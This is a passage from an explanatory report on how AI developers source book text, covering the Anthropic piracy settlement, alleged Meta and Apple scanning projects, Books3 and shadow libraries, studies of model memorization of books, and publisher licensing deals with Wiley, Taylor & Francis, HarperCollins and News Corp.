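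The settlement covers more than 482,000 books, and rights holders have claimed about 91% of them, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Dividing $1.5 billion by 482,000 gives about $3,100 per book, or about $2,900 after lawyers' fees. If an author and a publisher both hold rights in a book, they share its payment.

Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies, so the great majority earned rights holders nothing. Many were duplicates, and Alsup counted five copies of Bartz's novel *The Herd*. The settlement also required each book to have a timely registration with the US Copyright Office and an ISBN (the number that identifies an edition) or Amazon's equivalent. Writers outside the United States often have no reason to register there, so Anthropic could have trained a model on their books without owing them anything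 under the settlement.

According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, the first payments, about 70% of each award, should go out in the week of 23 November 2026, and the rest should follow Anthropic's final payment into the fund. Two law firms left out of the fee award have appealed, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*. Some authors and publishers withdrew from the settlement and are suing separately.

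### Meta's Project Vellum and Apple's Project Borders

Meta's statements show that Project Vellum exists. *Meta's verified answers name the executives* (2026), published by PayAuthors, a website that tracks copyright cases for authors, describes sworn answers that Meta gave in a lawsuit by the publisher Entrepreneur Media. The publisher had asked who approved decisions to acquire or scan physical books, and Meta named the executives.

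The project's purpose and scale are still only alleged. On 19 October 2026, two law firms filed five nearly identical complaints against Meta. PayAuthors' *231 authors file four parallel suits against Meta over Llama and Muse* (2026) covers the first four, and PayAuthors' *A fifth suit from the same firms* (2026) covers the last, which added 61 plaintiffs for a total of 292. The plaintiffs allege that Meta bought printed books in bulk from about the middle of 2025, scanned them and used the text to train its Muse models. They also allege that it trained its earlier Llama models on books from shadow libraries. Meta had not responded when the fifth complaint was reported.

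In another case, authors have described a Meta slide deck that labelled pirated book collections "Unsafe" and cited the Anthropic ruling as the reason for Project Vellum. Entangled Text's *Meta called pirated book sites 'unsafe' and switched to scanning print books* (2026), published by a company that sells AI writing software, reports their account. Meta is trying to keep its lawyers' reasoning sealed. The timing is consistent with the account, since Alsup issued the Anthropic ruling in June 2025. If the authors have described the deck accurately, one trial judge's decision led Meta to change its source of books within months.

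The evidence on Apple is weaker. Two authors filed Hendrix v. Apple as a proposed class action on 5 September 2025, according to Law360's *Hendrix et al v. Apple Inc* (2025). They first accused the company of training on pirated books, then amended their complaint to add a book scanning project called Project Borders. The Publisher's *Apple ran its own book scanning project, court papers say* (2026) reports the allegation that Apple started the project in 2025, and notes that the court agreed to keep some details sealed. Sealing protects confidential information and does not mean the court found the allegations true.

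According to The Bookseller's *Apple accused of scanning physical books for AI training*, the authors claim that Apple expanded the scanning project after working out that it could buy and digitize books for less than publishers would charge to license e-books. Entangled Text's *Apple scanned print books for its AI* (2026) adds that the complaint quotes an Apple engineer on building a repository of all the world's printed information, and that Apple wants the number of scans kept secret.

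The authors also object that Apple kept the books, which their lawyers at Keller Rohrback say it stores in permanent private libraries for future AI development. Under Alsup's reasoning, this complaint would be much stronger for pirated books than for purchased ones, because he allowed Anthropic to keep its scans of books it had bought. The judge in the Apple case, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, doesn't have to follow him.

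### What a scanned book costs

No price per scanned book is public. The Anthropic filings redact both the number of books scanned and the cost, but the Post's description is enough for a rough estimate:

cost per book = total spending ÷ number of books

The estimate takes "tens of millions of dollars" to mean $20 million to $90 million. "Millions of books" has no upper limit, so the table uses two million and five million. The estimate also assumes that the total covers buying and scanning the books but not Anthropic's own staff, storage and legal costs.

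| Total spending | Cost per book, 2 million books | Cost per book, 5 million books |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $10 | $4 |
| $50 million | $25 | $10 |
| $90 million | $45 | $18 |

The likely cost per book is therefore between $4 and $45. It would be higher if the Post's total excludes scanning, which is possible given its wording. The middle of the range is at least plausible compared with a 2005 guess of $10 per book for Google, roughly $17 at today's prices, although Google borrowed its books and had to return them undamaged.

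The cost per useful book is higher. Large batches of used books contain many copies of the same titles, and Anthropic trained each model on only a fraction of its scans. If half the books were duplicates or went unused, the cost of each remaining book would double.

Anthropic's piracy settlement works out at about 70 times the highest figure in the table, $45, for each book it covers. Spread across all seven million downloaded copies, it comes to $214 each, almost five times that figure. The company downloaded the books to save time and money, but buying them would have been much cheaper.

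The estimate also makes the allegation about Apple's reasoning credible but can't confirm it. A publisher would have to license a typical e-book for less than about $45 to compete on price, and the few reported licence prices for books are far higher. But a licence offers more, including text without OCR errors and protection if a higher court rejects the fair use argument.

Two million books contain a modest amount of text compared with a web crawl. If a modern book averages 120,000 tokens, about half the length of a Harvard volume, they contain 240 billion tokens, about as many as the Harvard release. Even so, Alsup wrote that Anthropic had become convinced that books were the most cost-effective way to build a world-class model.

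### What bulk buying brings in and leaves out

Among used-book companies, Better World Books collects donations and library discards, and World of Books takes stock that British charity shops cannot sell. Their warehouses are therefore likely to be full of popular novels, biographies, cookbooks and outdated textbooks from the past few decades. Harvard's librarians, by contrast, bought scholarly books and kept them. A developer with both collections would have many nineteenth-century works of law and philosophy and many commercial books from the late twentieth century.

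Price probably affects the selection too. A specialist monograph with a print run of 400 copies can cost more than $100 even used. A buyer who wants as many titles as possible will buy twenty paperbacks instead. Anthropic might have made exceptions for important academic books, but nothing in the published record shows how much it was willing to pay for a single title.

Neither the ruling nor the Post gives the languages of the books. The two named suppliers are American and British and deal overwhelmingly in English, so most of Anthropic's purchases were probably in English. A developer could also buy in bulk in Germany or Japan, which have large used-book trades. Buying books in Hausa, a language of tens of millions of people in West Africa, would be harder. Writers in northern Nigeria print popular Hausa novels cheaply and sell them in local markets, and few reach an international distributor.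 Paying more would not solve this quickly, because someone would first have to find the books in those markets.

Ordering by ISBN narrows the choice of books further. Buyers can order in bulk by taking a list of ISBNs from a publisher's catalogue or a commercial database such as ISBNdb and sending it to many sellers at once. But British publishers only began using the system's forerunner in 1967, ISBNs became an international standard in 1970, and China joined in the 1980s. An older book has an ISBN only if a publisher later reissued it, so a list of ISBNs leaves out most older books that publishers didn't think would still sell.

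Library scans of public-domain books and orders by ISBN both leave a gap in the middle of the twentieth century. Public-domain releases in the United States stop at books published before 1931, and most books from then until about 1970 have no ISBN. A developer who combined the two sources would get *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, which has stayed in print, but would miss most of the forgotten novels, union histories and colonial-era memoirs published around the same time. Buying unsorted batches of used books would fill some of the gap. Alsup's account does not show whether Anthropic bought by ISBN, in batches or both.

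An ISBN also identifies an edition, not a work. The hardback, paperback and anniversary editions of a novel have different numbers, so a list with no repeated ISBNs can still contain the same book several times. Small presses, churches and local societies often don't use ISBNs, because they never sell through bookshops.

### Unexplained bulk orders and the fate of rare books

By 2026, booksellers had begun to suspect that AI companies were behind unusual orders. De Vries, a Dutch dealer in old and rare books, told Fortune (2026) about an emailed request for some 3,000 books. He said he rarely gets orders by email, and never for more than one book, because his stock is expensive and he doesn't trade in bulk. The email did not mention AI or say what the books were for. The connection to AI is an inference from the size of the order and from what was already public about Anthropic.

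Booksellers often can't check such a suspicion, because a buyer can order through an intermediary. Anthropic's planning document shows that at least one company wanted to keep its project quiet. Sellers may have supplied AI companies without knowing it, but they may equally have mistaken an ordinary wholesaler or a fraudulent email for an AI company.

Some people in the book trade fear that scanning is destroying the last surviving copies of books. Scott Brown, an American bookseller whom Pedersen (2026) interviewed for the Orange County Register, believes AI companies are destroying more books than people think. Even if he is right, a high total would be weak evidence that rare books are being lost, because the cheapest used books are usually the ones with the most surviving copies. Neither Alsup's ruling nor the Post's report identifies a title whose last surviving copy Project Panama destroyed.

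Proof would require comparing the companies' lists of scanned books with library catalogues. Anthropic has a catalogue of its scans but has not published it. Even a full comparison could miss copies in private homes and in libraries without online catalogues. The risk is probably greatest for cheap, obscure books that libraries never collected, such as local histories and community cookbooks. A dealer might sell one in a mixed batch without realizing it was rare.

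If that has happened, the text may survive only in an AI company's files. Alsup's ruling on scanned books relied partly on Anthropic keeping the scans inside the company, so giving a library the scan of a lost book could weaken the legal argument that allowed Anthropic to make it.

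## Books3 and other pirated collections: what including a book does to a model's knowledge

Anthropic downloaded Books3, a free collection of 196,640 pirated e-books, in 2021, and was not the only developer to use it. A list of its titles is public, so researchers can check whether models know its books better than comparable books outside the collection.

### Where Books3 came from

Shawn Presser, a programmer, compiled Books3 in October 2020 from files in Bibliotik, a shadow library. He wanted to recreate the kind of book data that OpenAI had presumably used for GPT-3 (Jia and Nagaraj, *Cloze Encounters*, 2025). EleutherAI, a group that builds open alternatives to commercial models, then included Books3 in the Pile, an 825-gigabyte public dataset. Models trained on Books3 include Meta's Llama models and EleutherAI's Pythia models (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, *Extracting memorized pieces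 of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, 2025). OpenAI and Google have not disclosed whether they used it. Its public download sites have since removed the full text because of copyright complaints.

Presser did not reply when Jia and Nagaraj asked how the books were chosen. Penguin Random House published more than 30,000 of the titles, HarperCollins 14,000, Macmillan 7,000 and Oxford University Press 1,800, so these four account for over a quarter of the collection. Almost 80% of the books date from 2000 to 2019, and nearly 14% from 2013 and 2014 alone. Bibliotik's users were probably especially active in those two years, since publishers did not suddenly produce more books. The Harvard scans, which are mostly of nineteenth- and early twentieth-century books, hardly overlap with Books3.

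### What people upload to shadow libraries

Books3 is tiny compared with the largest shadow libraries. *MajinBook* (Mazières and Poibeau, 2025) reports 77.6 million files listed in two of them, Library Genesis (LibGen) and Z-Library. LibGen began around 2008 as a way to share academic texts and grew out of samizdat, the secret copying of forbidden writing in the Soviet Union. It was mainly a Russian-language archive until 2011, when it absorbed the collection of another site, Library.nu.

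Users decide what these libraries contain by uploading books they own or can copy. On some sites they can also ask other users for a missing title. A book is therefore included only if at least one person has a copy, an internet connection and a reason to share it. Librarians chose the books in HathiTrust, the university libraries' shared collection. The table compares the languages of the books in the two kinds of collection.

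| Language | Shadow-library e-books (15.2 million) | Shadow-library PDFs (50.5 million) | HathiTrust (18.9 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 47.93% | 85.97% | 54.95% |
| Chinese | 9.59% | 2.35% | 3.26% |
| Spanish | 9.45% | 0.94% | 5.44% |
| French | 8.26% | 1.09% | 7.04% |
| German | 5.94% | 3.96% | 8.61% |
| Russian | 4.31% | 3.45% | 2.85% |
| Bulgarian | 1.36% | 0.11% | 0.14% |
| Japanese | 0.75% | 0.09% | 3.07% |
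| Arabic | 0.57% | 0.05% | 1.05% |
| Hindi | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.25% |

Mazières and Poibeau point out that the e-books are more varied in language than HathiTrust, but this is true only of that format. PDFs outnumber the e-books by more than three to one, and English makes up about 77% of the two formats together.

Uploading also leaves some languages with far more or fewer books than their number of speakers would suggest. The percentages imply about 207,000 e-books in Bulgarian, which has fewer than ten million speakers, and about 3,000 in Hindi, which has hundreds of millions. HathiTrust has roughly 26,000 volumes in Bulgarian and 47,000 in Hindi. A few dedicated uploaders, or one bulk copy of a national website, could account for the Bulgarian e-book figure. The e-book figures count files, many of which are copies or editions of the same book.

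The e-books are also much more recent than HathiTrust's volumes. The number of HathiTrust volumes rises fairly steadily with each decade of publication, while the number of e-books rises ever more steeply towards the present. Older works are in the e-book collection mostly because a publisher thought a digital edition would sell. But the e-books have none of the OCR errors found in scanned books, which makes them attractive to developers.

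MajinBook is a catalogue that matches these e-books with entries on Goodreads, Amazon's site for rating and reviewing books. It lists 539,530 works in English, each with a first publication date and reader ratings, but only 47,960 in French, 35,559 in German and 30,169 in Spanish. English makes up 83% of the matches but less than half of the e-book files. This is because Goodreads, whose users are disproportionately white, female and American, has fewer entries for books in other languages. Mazières and Poibeau suggest that AI researchers on small budgets could use the ratings to pick out the most visible works. The selection would then reflect the tastes of Goodreads users as well as those of the uploaders.

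### Testing a model's knowledge of 12,916 books

Jia and Nagaraj, of the University of California, Berkeley, tested six models on 12,916 books, 6,349 of which were in Books3. They used the name cloze, a method Chang and colleagues developed in 2023. Software selects up to 100 passages per book, each 40 to 60 tokens long and containing exactly one name, and replaces the name with a blank. The model must then supply the name without being told which book the passage is from. In one example, from Rick Riordan's *The Lightning Thief*, the passage ends "[MASK] pulled his feet up onto the branch", and the answer is Grover. People who see only the passage score about zero, while the models averaged between 4% and 16%.

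Comparing the average scores of the two groups would not be enough, because pirates prefer books that people want to read. Models may know those books better simply because more websites discuss them. Jia and Nagaraj dealt with this by using an instrumental variable, a factor that affects whether a book was in Books3 but should not affect the model's score in any other way. They chose the year of publication, and calculated for each year:

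share of year = (Books3 books first published that year) ÷ (all books in Books3)

A book from 2018 was much more likely to be in Books3 than one from 2022. In the researchers' sample, each additional percentage point in a year's share raised a book's chance of being in Books3 by about 7.7 percentage points. The researchers then tested whether books from well-covered years also had higher scores. To use invented figures, if books from well-covered years scored 1.5 points higher than others and were 50 percentage points more likely to be in Books3, the estimated effect of inclusion would be 1.5 ÷ 0.5, or 3 points.

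| Model | Average score | Gain from inclusion in Books3 | Gain relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12% | 2.8 points | 23.4% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 2.3 points | 21.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15% | 1.3 points | 8.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 14% | 1.0 points | 7.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16% | 1.1 points | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 0.1 points | not distinguishable from zero |

The relative gains sound large because the averages are low. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, a gain of 23.4% means about three more correct names per 100 passages. For Claude and Gemini, the gain is about one more name per 100, with a margin of error that only just excludes zero. The smaller Llama model's result suggests that a model needs a certain size to retain details like these. Newer models have since replaced all six.

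The estimated effect of Books3 may partly reflect piracy or the web in general, because a book's publication year can affect scores in other ways. GPT-3.5 Turbo's training data ended in September 2021, so the model could hardly have learned about a 2022 book from any source, including reviews. Other shadow libraries also hold many e-books from the years that Books3 covers best.

Jia and Nagaraj needed the full text of every book to write the questions, and they took it from LibGen, so the comparison books had been pirated too. A developer that trained on LibGen would have had those books as well, and its model would show a smaller gain from Books3. This could be why Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta certainly trained on Books3, gained less than the GPT models. The study also has no data on books that nobody had pirated.

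### Why obscure books gain most

Jia and Nagaraj divided the books into four groups by their number of Goodreads reviews, from fewer than ten to more than 1,000. Including a book in Books3 improved models' knowledge most for the less popular books. They attribute this to substitutes for the full text, such as summaries and reviews, which are plentiful for famous novels but may not exist for little-read books.

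For books with more than 1,000 reviews, the estimated effect of inclusion in Books3 was negative, which Jia and Nagaraj call puzzling. The study's design may explain this result. The sample includes books from earlier centuries, and the popular ones are usually classics whose full text is free online. Models know these classics very well even though Books3 contains almost no books from the years they were published, which would make inclusion appear to reduce a model's knowledge.

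Cooper and colleagues provide separate evidence that models pick up famous writing without the book. They measured how much of 200 books from Books3 they could get 14 downloadable models to reproduce word for word. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

probability of the passage = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Each p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. Even if every p were 90%, the result would be only about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorized if the result was at least 0.1%, or one success in 1,000 attempts.

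Microsoft's Phi 4, one of the 14 models, was not trained on whole copyrighted books. It could still reproduce four short stretches of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, all famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. Similarly, the seven largest models had all memorized the same passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, and these passages appear on many websites.

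A book could be in the corpus and still be barely memorized. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* so thoroughly that Cooper and colleagues could generate nearly the whole book from its first few words. But they could extract less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, from any model they tested, and on average Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of the passages sampled from Books3. Longer prompts reveal more memorized text. Coverage of *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80% when the prompt grew from 50 tokens to 800. Cooper and colleagues picked half of their 200 books by hand, so the results don't describe Books3 as a whole.

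Models therefore have the most knowledge of famous books, but including a book makes the most difference when it is obscure. Leaving out J. K. Rowling's novels would barely reduce her presence in a model, whereas the author of a regional history with six reviews could lose nearly all of theirs. Obscure books are also less likely to be in a shadow library, because fewer people own them and even fewer will upload them. If inclusion has the same effect for unpirated books, uploaders are most likely to miss the authors who would gain most from it, though those authors may not want to be included without payment.

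### What Sag's objection leaves standing

Matthew Sag, a law professor who studies copyright and AI, objected to the word "performance" in the title and conclusions of Jia and Nagaraj's study. In *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance* (2025), he calls the headline gain of 21–23% an artifact of the method. Chang and colleagues had used the name cloze to detect memorization. In Sag's view, Jia and Nagaraj relabelled the same test as a measure of how good a model is.

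Filling in a blank is very similar to the next-token prediction used in pretraining, so it would be surprising if having the exact text did not help. But people use models to summarize, translate, draft and reason, and a better memory for characters' names need not improve any of these. Sag concludes that the score reveals "almost nothing" about performance. He adds that the instrumental variable can't solve this problem, because even a perfect causal estimate would still measure only name recall. Jia and Nagaraj acknowledge that the test is narrow, but Sag expects readers in courts and legislatures to remember the headline without the caveat.

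Sag is right that the 23% figure doesn't show that pirated books made GPT-3.5 Turbo 23% better, and it is no basis for setting the price of a licence. But he accepts that access to Books3 measurably affected what models can recall, and his argument does not affect the difference between popular and obscure books. Recall of individual books is much more relevant to whose writing a model knows than to how useful the model is.

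Even then, a name is a small part of a book. About 71% of the sampled books with a recorded genre are non-fiction, and a model could name a general in a military history without being able to explain the historian's argument. Jia and Nagaraj propose adding summaries and critical analysis to the test, which would come closer to measuring what people ordinarily mean by knowledge.

### Paywalled O'Reilly books in OpenAI's models

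When a developer doesn't disclose its sources, researchers can look for signs that a model recognizes a particular text. Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, tried this with 34 technology books from O'Reilly Media, which had no licensing agreement with OpenAI. Parts of each book are free to preview online, and the rest is behind a paywall.

They split the books into 13,962 paragraphs and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write three paraphrases of each. They asked OpenAI's models to pick out the original from the four versions, repeating the question in all 24 possible orders so that a preference for a particular answer position could not affect the result. A capable model can often recognize human writing without having trained on it. GPT-4o chose correctly 78% of the time even for books published after its training data ended in October 2023. Its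 results on older books, which OpenAI could have used, therefore need to be compared with its results on newer ones, which OpenAI presumably could not have used.

Rosenblat and colleagues summarize that comparison as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen older book has a higher recognition score than a randomly chosen newer one. A value of 0.5 means the scores don't separate the two groups at all, and 1 means they separate them perfectly. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

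| Model | Paywalled text | Free previews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.82 (0.60–0.96) | 0.64 (0.36–0.93) |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.56 (0.28–0.83) | 0.55 (0.20–0.84) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.54 (0.28–0.77) | 0.64 (0.39–0.86) |

Only GPT-4o's result for paywalled text is clearly better than chance. It comes from 24 books, 19 older and five newer, which make 95 pairs of one older and one newer book. The older book had the higher score in about 78 of those pairs.

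Books3 can't explain most of this result, because 12 of the 19 older books came out after Presser compiled it. Rosenblat and colleagues found all the tested books in LibGen and consider it a possible source. They also mention less troubling ones, such as quotations on websites and passages users pasted into ChatGPT.

Five newer books is a very small sample, and two of them were partly available as early releases before October 2023. Including those two probably made the measured effect smaller. Leaving out one of them, *Building Green Software*, raised GPT-4o's score for all text from 0.79 to 0.86. The overall pattern also held when other models wrote the paraphrases.

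The evidence that GPT-4o knows paywalled text better than free text is much less convincing. The free previews are mostly chapter openings, which are written differently from the rest of a book. When Rosenblat and colleagues compared passages just before and just after the paywall, the difference disappeared. They also have an interest in the outcome, because one of them, Tim O'Reilly, is the chief executive of O'Reilly Media, and the O'Reilly Foundation partly funded the work.

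OpenAI has since replaced all three models, and the test may not work on their successors. As models get better at telling human writing from paraphrases, they more often choose correctly even when they haven't trained on the book. Rosenblat and colleagues estimate that once a model picks out more than 96% of original passages it hasn't seen, the difference between individual paragraphs it trained on and those it didn't could become undetectable.

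### Perplexity with and without Books3

The tests so far measure what a model knows about particular books. Books3 might also make a model better at predicting other kinds of text. Researchers measure this with perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Again, p is the probability the model gives each correct token. A perplexity of 3 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

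*Stacked from One* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of Llama 2 7B, a small, long-superseded Meta model from 2023. Researchers had trained these versions further to handle longer inputs, using two methods called YaRN and CEPE, with or without Books3 in the additional training data. The table shows each version's perplexity on inputs of about 8,000 tokens.

| Test text | YaRN, with Books3 | YaRN, without | CEPE, with Books3 | CEPE, without |
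|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 2.96 | 3.30 | 2.84 | 3.02 |
| Books published before 1919 | 6.02 | 6.59 | 6.24 | 6.40 |
| Mathematical writing | 2.47 | 2.68 | 2.33 | 2.43 |

Perplexity was higher without Books3 in every case, by 3% to 11%. The largest difference was for scientific papers, so the benefit does not seem to come only from remembering novels. Han and colleagues suggest that professional authors' well-organized prose helps models predict text in general. They did not test this explanation, which resembles Anthropic's reasons for wanting edited books.

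The comparison is not a controlled experiment. Han and colleagues used published code to reproduce the CEPE result without Books3, so the training runs may have differed in other ways. More importantly, Meta had already trained Llama 2 on Books3. The figures therefore show the effect of further training on such books, and probably understate how much worse a model would do if it had never been trained on them. Measuring that difference would take a controlled experiment, such as the one researchers in Norway ran with licensed books and newspapers.

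## Publisher licensing deals: who sells, who buys and which texts are covered

AI developers can also get recent books and articles by paying publishers for permission. Anthropic let its talks with publishers lapse in 2024, but other companies have signed many deals. *AI licensing strategy for UK publishers* (Woods, 2026) draws on a tracker of 73 publicly known agreements. The announcements of these deals rarely list the works covered, and other agreements are confidential.

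STM's *UK Publishers Association publishes comprehensive account of AI content licensing* summarizes a March 2026 report by the association, which represents British book and journal publishers. According to the report, these publishers have licensed text and data mining, in which software searches large collections for patterns, for over a decade. Licences to train AI models had emerged by 2023. Licences for retrieval, in which a system looks up a text when someone asks a question, are now a growing part of the market.

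### What a licence contains

A licence sets out which works the developer may use, for what purpose, for how long and at what price. *AI Licensing* (Haynes, 2025), a pricing guide written for the agricultural non-profit CABI, describes the usual terms for training. The developer may use the text permanently but may not display or redistribute it, and does not have to credit the author. If a contract covers word-for-word copying, it usually allows the model to reproduce up to 500 characters, or about 100 words.

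A retrieval licence typically lasts one to three years and requires the developer to cite the source. Training licences cost more because a developer can't easily remove a text from a finished model. Haynes suggests charging 15 times a subscription product's annual price for permanent training rights, since 15 years is a rough industry estimate of how long research stays useful.

Publishers benefit from non-exclusive licences because they can license the same text to other buyers. Whether they must ask authors first depends on the authors' contracts, and many academic authors have signed over most of their rights.

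Haynes lists prices from academic licensing deals for permanent training rights:

| Type of work | High | Middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestselling book | $3,000 | $1,500 | $100 |
| Academic textbook | $2,500 | $1,250 | $350 |
| Academic monograph | $1,500 | $550 | $100 |
| Journal article, digital file | $15 | $7 | $3 |
| Journal article, scanned | $5 | $3 | $1 |

These figures are rough. Haynes advises publishers on such deals and does not name the buyers or sellers, and elsewhere the guide puts the top price per book at $2,000. Developers have paid far less for public-domain works that were not yet online, as little as $3.25 each.

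Haynes also reports that print distributors have received orders for publishers' full catalogues, apparently from AI companies planning to scan the books. Haynes finds this odd because a licence would probably cost about the same or less. Apple allegedly concluded the opposite about e-books. Both could be right, because academic monographs cost far more in print than used paperbacks do.

### Wiley

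Wiley, a US publisher of journals, textbooks and professional books, earned $49 million from AI in the year to April 2026, up 23%, according to its *Research and AI Momentum, Record Margins and Cash Flow Growth* (2026). This was about 3% of its total revenue. Most of the AI revenue came in the first three months, for which Publishers Weekly's *Wiley Touts AI Strengths in First Quarter Report* (2025) gives a figure of $29 million, equal to 59% of the year's total.

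In the *Q4 2026 John Wiley & Sons Inc Earnings Call*, Wiley's chief executive, Matthew Kissner, told investors that four developers of large language models buy its text for training, and that most of them have bought more than once. Separately, he said, 19 companies subscribe to collections of research for their own AI tools. Twelve of the 19 are in the life sciences, and seven of the world's ten largest drug companies subscribe. A typical subscriber pays a six-figure sum each year for one collection, used by one department.

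Recurring AI revenue from these subscriptions rose from about $1 million to $8 million. Kissner expects it to double or triple in the next year and total AI revenue to pass $50 million. If the total is only just over $50 million, one-off sales, presumably mostly for training, would fall from $41 million to between $26 million and $34 million.

Wiley's revenue can't be converted into a price per book without knowing how many works each customer licensed. The closest available estimate comes from Nexus, a service through which Wiley licenses text for 41 other publishers. Those publishers have nearly 100,000 books in total, and Nexus brought in $19 million during the year, or about $190 per book. The actual price could be much higher or lower, because Nexus also covers journals and videos, and developers may have licensed only some of the books or licensed the same book several times.

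The subjects in demand are mostly scientific. Kissner listed medicine, chemistry, materials science, engineering and agriculture as the fields most relevant to AI. He added economics and finance because Wiley had just bought Emerald Publishing, which specializes in them. He did not list history, literature or religion. Wiley's AI licensing revenue also fell in its textbook and professional book division, while it helped the research division grow.

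### Taylor & Francis and Microsoft

Informa, the British company that owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, disclosed a deal with Microsoft in May 2024. A spokesman confirmed that Microsoft would have non-exclusive access to "advanced learning content and data", according to The Bookseller's *Academic authors shocked after Taylor & Francis sells access to their research*. Informa was to receive more than $10 million for initial access, plus recurring payments of an undisclosed amount over the next three years, according to a passage quoted by infoDOCKET.

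AIhub's *An academic publisher has struck an AI data deal with Microsoft* (2024) lists four parts of Informa's deal: making Informa more productive, building an automated citation tool, building a research assistant, and giving Microsoft data to "help improve relevance and performance of AI systems". The wording of the last part could cover training, retrieval or both, but Times Higher Education and Bloomberg Law's *Academic Publishers Sign AI Deals as US Cuts Research Grants* (2025) describe it as training.

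Informa's announced terms don't include the number of works, so the price per book or article can't be calculated from them. At Haynes's middle prices, $10 million would pay for about 18,000 monographs or 1.4 million digital articles. At the lowest monograph price, it would pay for 100,000 monographs.

After a deal with a second buyer, Informa expected to make more than $75 million from AI partnerships in 2024, according to The Bookseller's *Taylor & Francis set to make £58m from AI in 2024*. It reported a third deal in 2025 without naming the customer, according to the deal record *Taylor & Francis / Informa → undisclosed*.

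Some authors, including Ruth Clemens, a lecturer in modern English literature at Leiden University, learned about the Microsoft deal by word of mouth. Clemens told The Bookseller she was shocked that Taylor & Francis had not publicized it more widely to authors. Authors also complained that they had no chance to opt out and received no extra payment. The publisher responded that it limits word-for-word copying and pays royalties according to each author's contract. This response doesn't settle the complaint about consent, because a contract can entitle an author to royalties without giving them any say in a sale.

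### HarperCollins and Microsoft

HarperCollins, one of the largest general publishers in the United States, announced its deal in November 2024. It is the only one of these four sellers with a publicly known price per book. The buyer pays $5,000 per book for a three-year license, split equally between author and publisher, and authors must opt in, according to Publishers Weekly's *Agents, Authors Question HarperCollins AI Deal* (2024). HarperCollins did not name the buyer, but Bloomberg identified it as Microsoft, citing an anonymous source.

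Fortune (2024) reports that HarperCollins told AFP the deal allows "limited use of select nonfiction backlist titles" for training and sets "clear guardrails" on what the models may produce. Backlist titles are books from earlier years that are still on sale. The offers may have extended beyond nonfiction, since Quill and Quire (2024) describes one for *Santa's Husband*, a picture book by Daniel Kibblesmith, who declined it. The Writers' Union of Canada (TWUC) questioned the equal split between author and publisher.

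The price of $5,000 per book for three years is high compared with other ways of getting a book. It is more than 100 times what Anthropic paid to buy and scan each book, even by the highest estimate of $45, and well above the top price Haynes reports for permanent rights. At $5,000 each, licensing the 196,640 books in Books3 for three years would have cost about $983 million, compared with about $20 million at Haynes's lowest price of $100. The total value of the HarperCollins deal is unknown because the publisher did not say how many books it covers.

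Asking authors for permission gives them a choice, but it also affects which books a developer gets. Writers who object to AI will decline, and publishers may struggle to reach the heirs of authors who have died. Asking also takes a lot of work. Cambridge University Press sought permission from 20,000 authors, according to The Bookseller's *HarperCollins signs contract with tech company to use limited number of titles*. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Who Controls Knowledge in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that MIT Press surveyed about 6,000 of its authors on AI training in late 2024 and received just over 850 written responses. If a similar proportion answered a request for permission and the publisher treated silence as refusal, at least 85% of its authors would be left out.

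### News Corp and OpenAI

News Corp owns The Wall Street Journal, the New York Post and many newspapers in Britain and Australia. A deal announced in May 2024 gives OpenAI access to current and archived articles from these papers. OpenAI may show their text in answers to users and use it "to enhance its products", according to its announcement, *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024). The announcement does not define "enhance", but an Associated Press story in Newsday describes the deal as covering both training and answers.

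Neither company disclosed the price or length of the deal, but The Wall Street Journal reported that it could be worth more than $250 million over five years. The price per article can't be calculated without knowing how many articles the deal covers. As a hypothetical example, if News Corp published 1,000 articles a day, the deal would pay about $137 per new article. If the deal also covered an archive of ten million articles, the average would fall to about $21.

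Meta later agreed to pay News Corp up to $50 million a year to use its content in AI products, according to *News generative AI deals revealed* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list kept by the trade publication Press Gazette. Together with News Corp's earlier deal, this could bring in around $100 million a year, about twice what Wiley earned from AI in its latest year.

### How much licensed text could affect training

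A licensing deal doesn't show how much weight a text received in training, since a developer can pay for a text and then not train on it. If the 100,000 books in Wiley's Nexus service average 120,000 tokens each, they contain 12 billion tokens, or 0.12% of a 10-trillion-token corpus. A developer who trained on them ten times would raise their share to about 1.2%.

Some deals may also change the legal status of text already in the training data without adding any new text. For example, the Books3 dataset contained many Oxford University Press titles before the press signed licensing deals. Tobitt reports that the Brazilian newspaper Folha settled a lawsuit against OpenAI by signing an agreement with the company. An AI company might sign a deal mainly to end a court case or to show recent news in its answers, so the price is poor evidence of how much a model learned from the text.

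### Which languages, countries and subjects sell

The known sellers are mostly large publishers in rich countries. Ithaka S+R, a US non-profit research organization, runs a tracker of academic publishers' licensing deals that lists buyers, prices and terms where they are known. Elsevier, one of the largest journal publishers, was not on it in October 2024, according to The Scholarly Kitchen (2024). The UK Publishers Association expects every major British academic publisher to be licensing text to AI developers by the end of 2026, according to Research Information's *Publishers call for AI transparency and copyright protection*.

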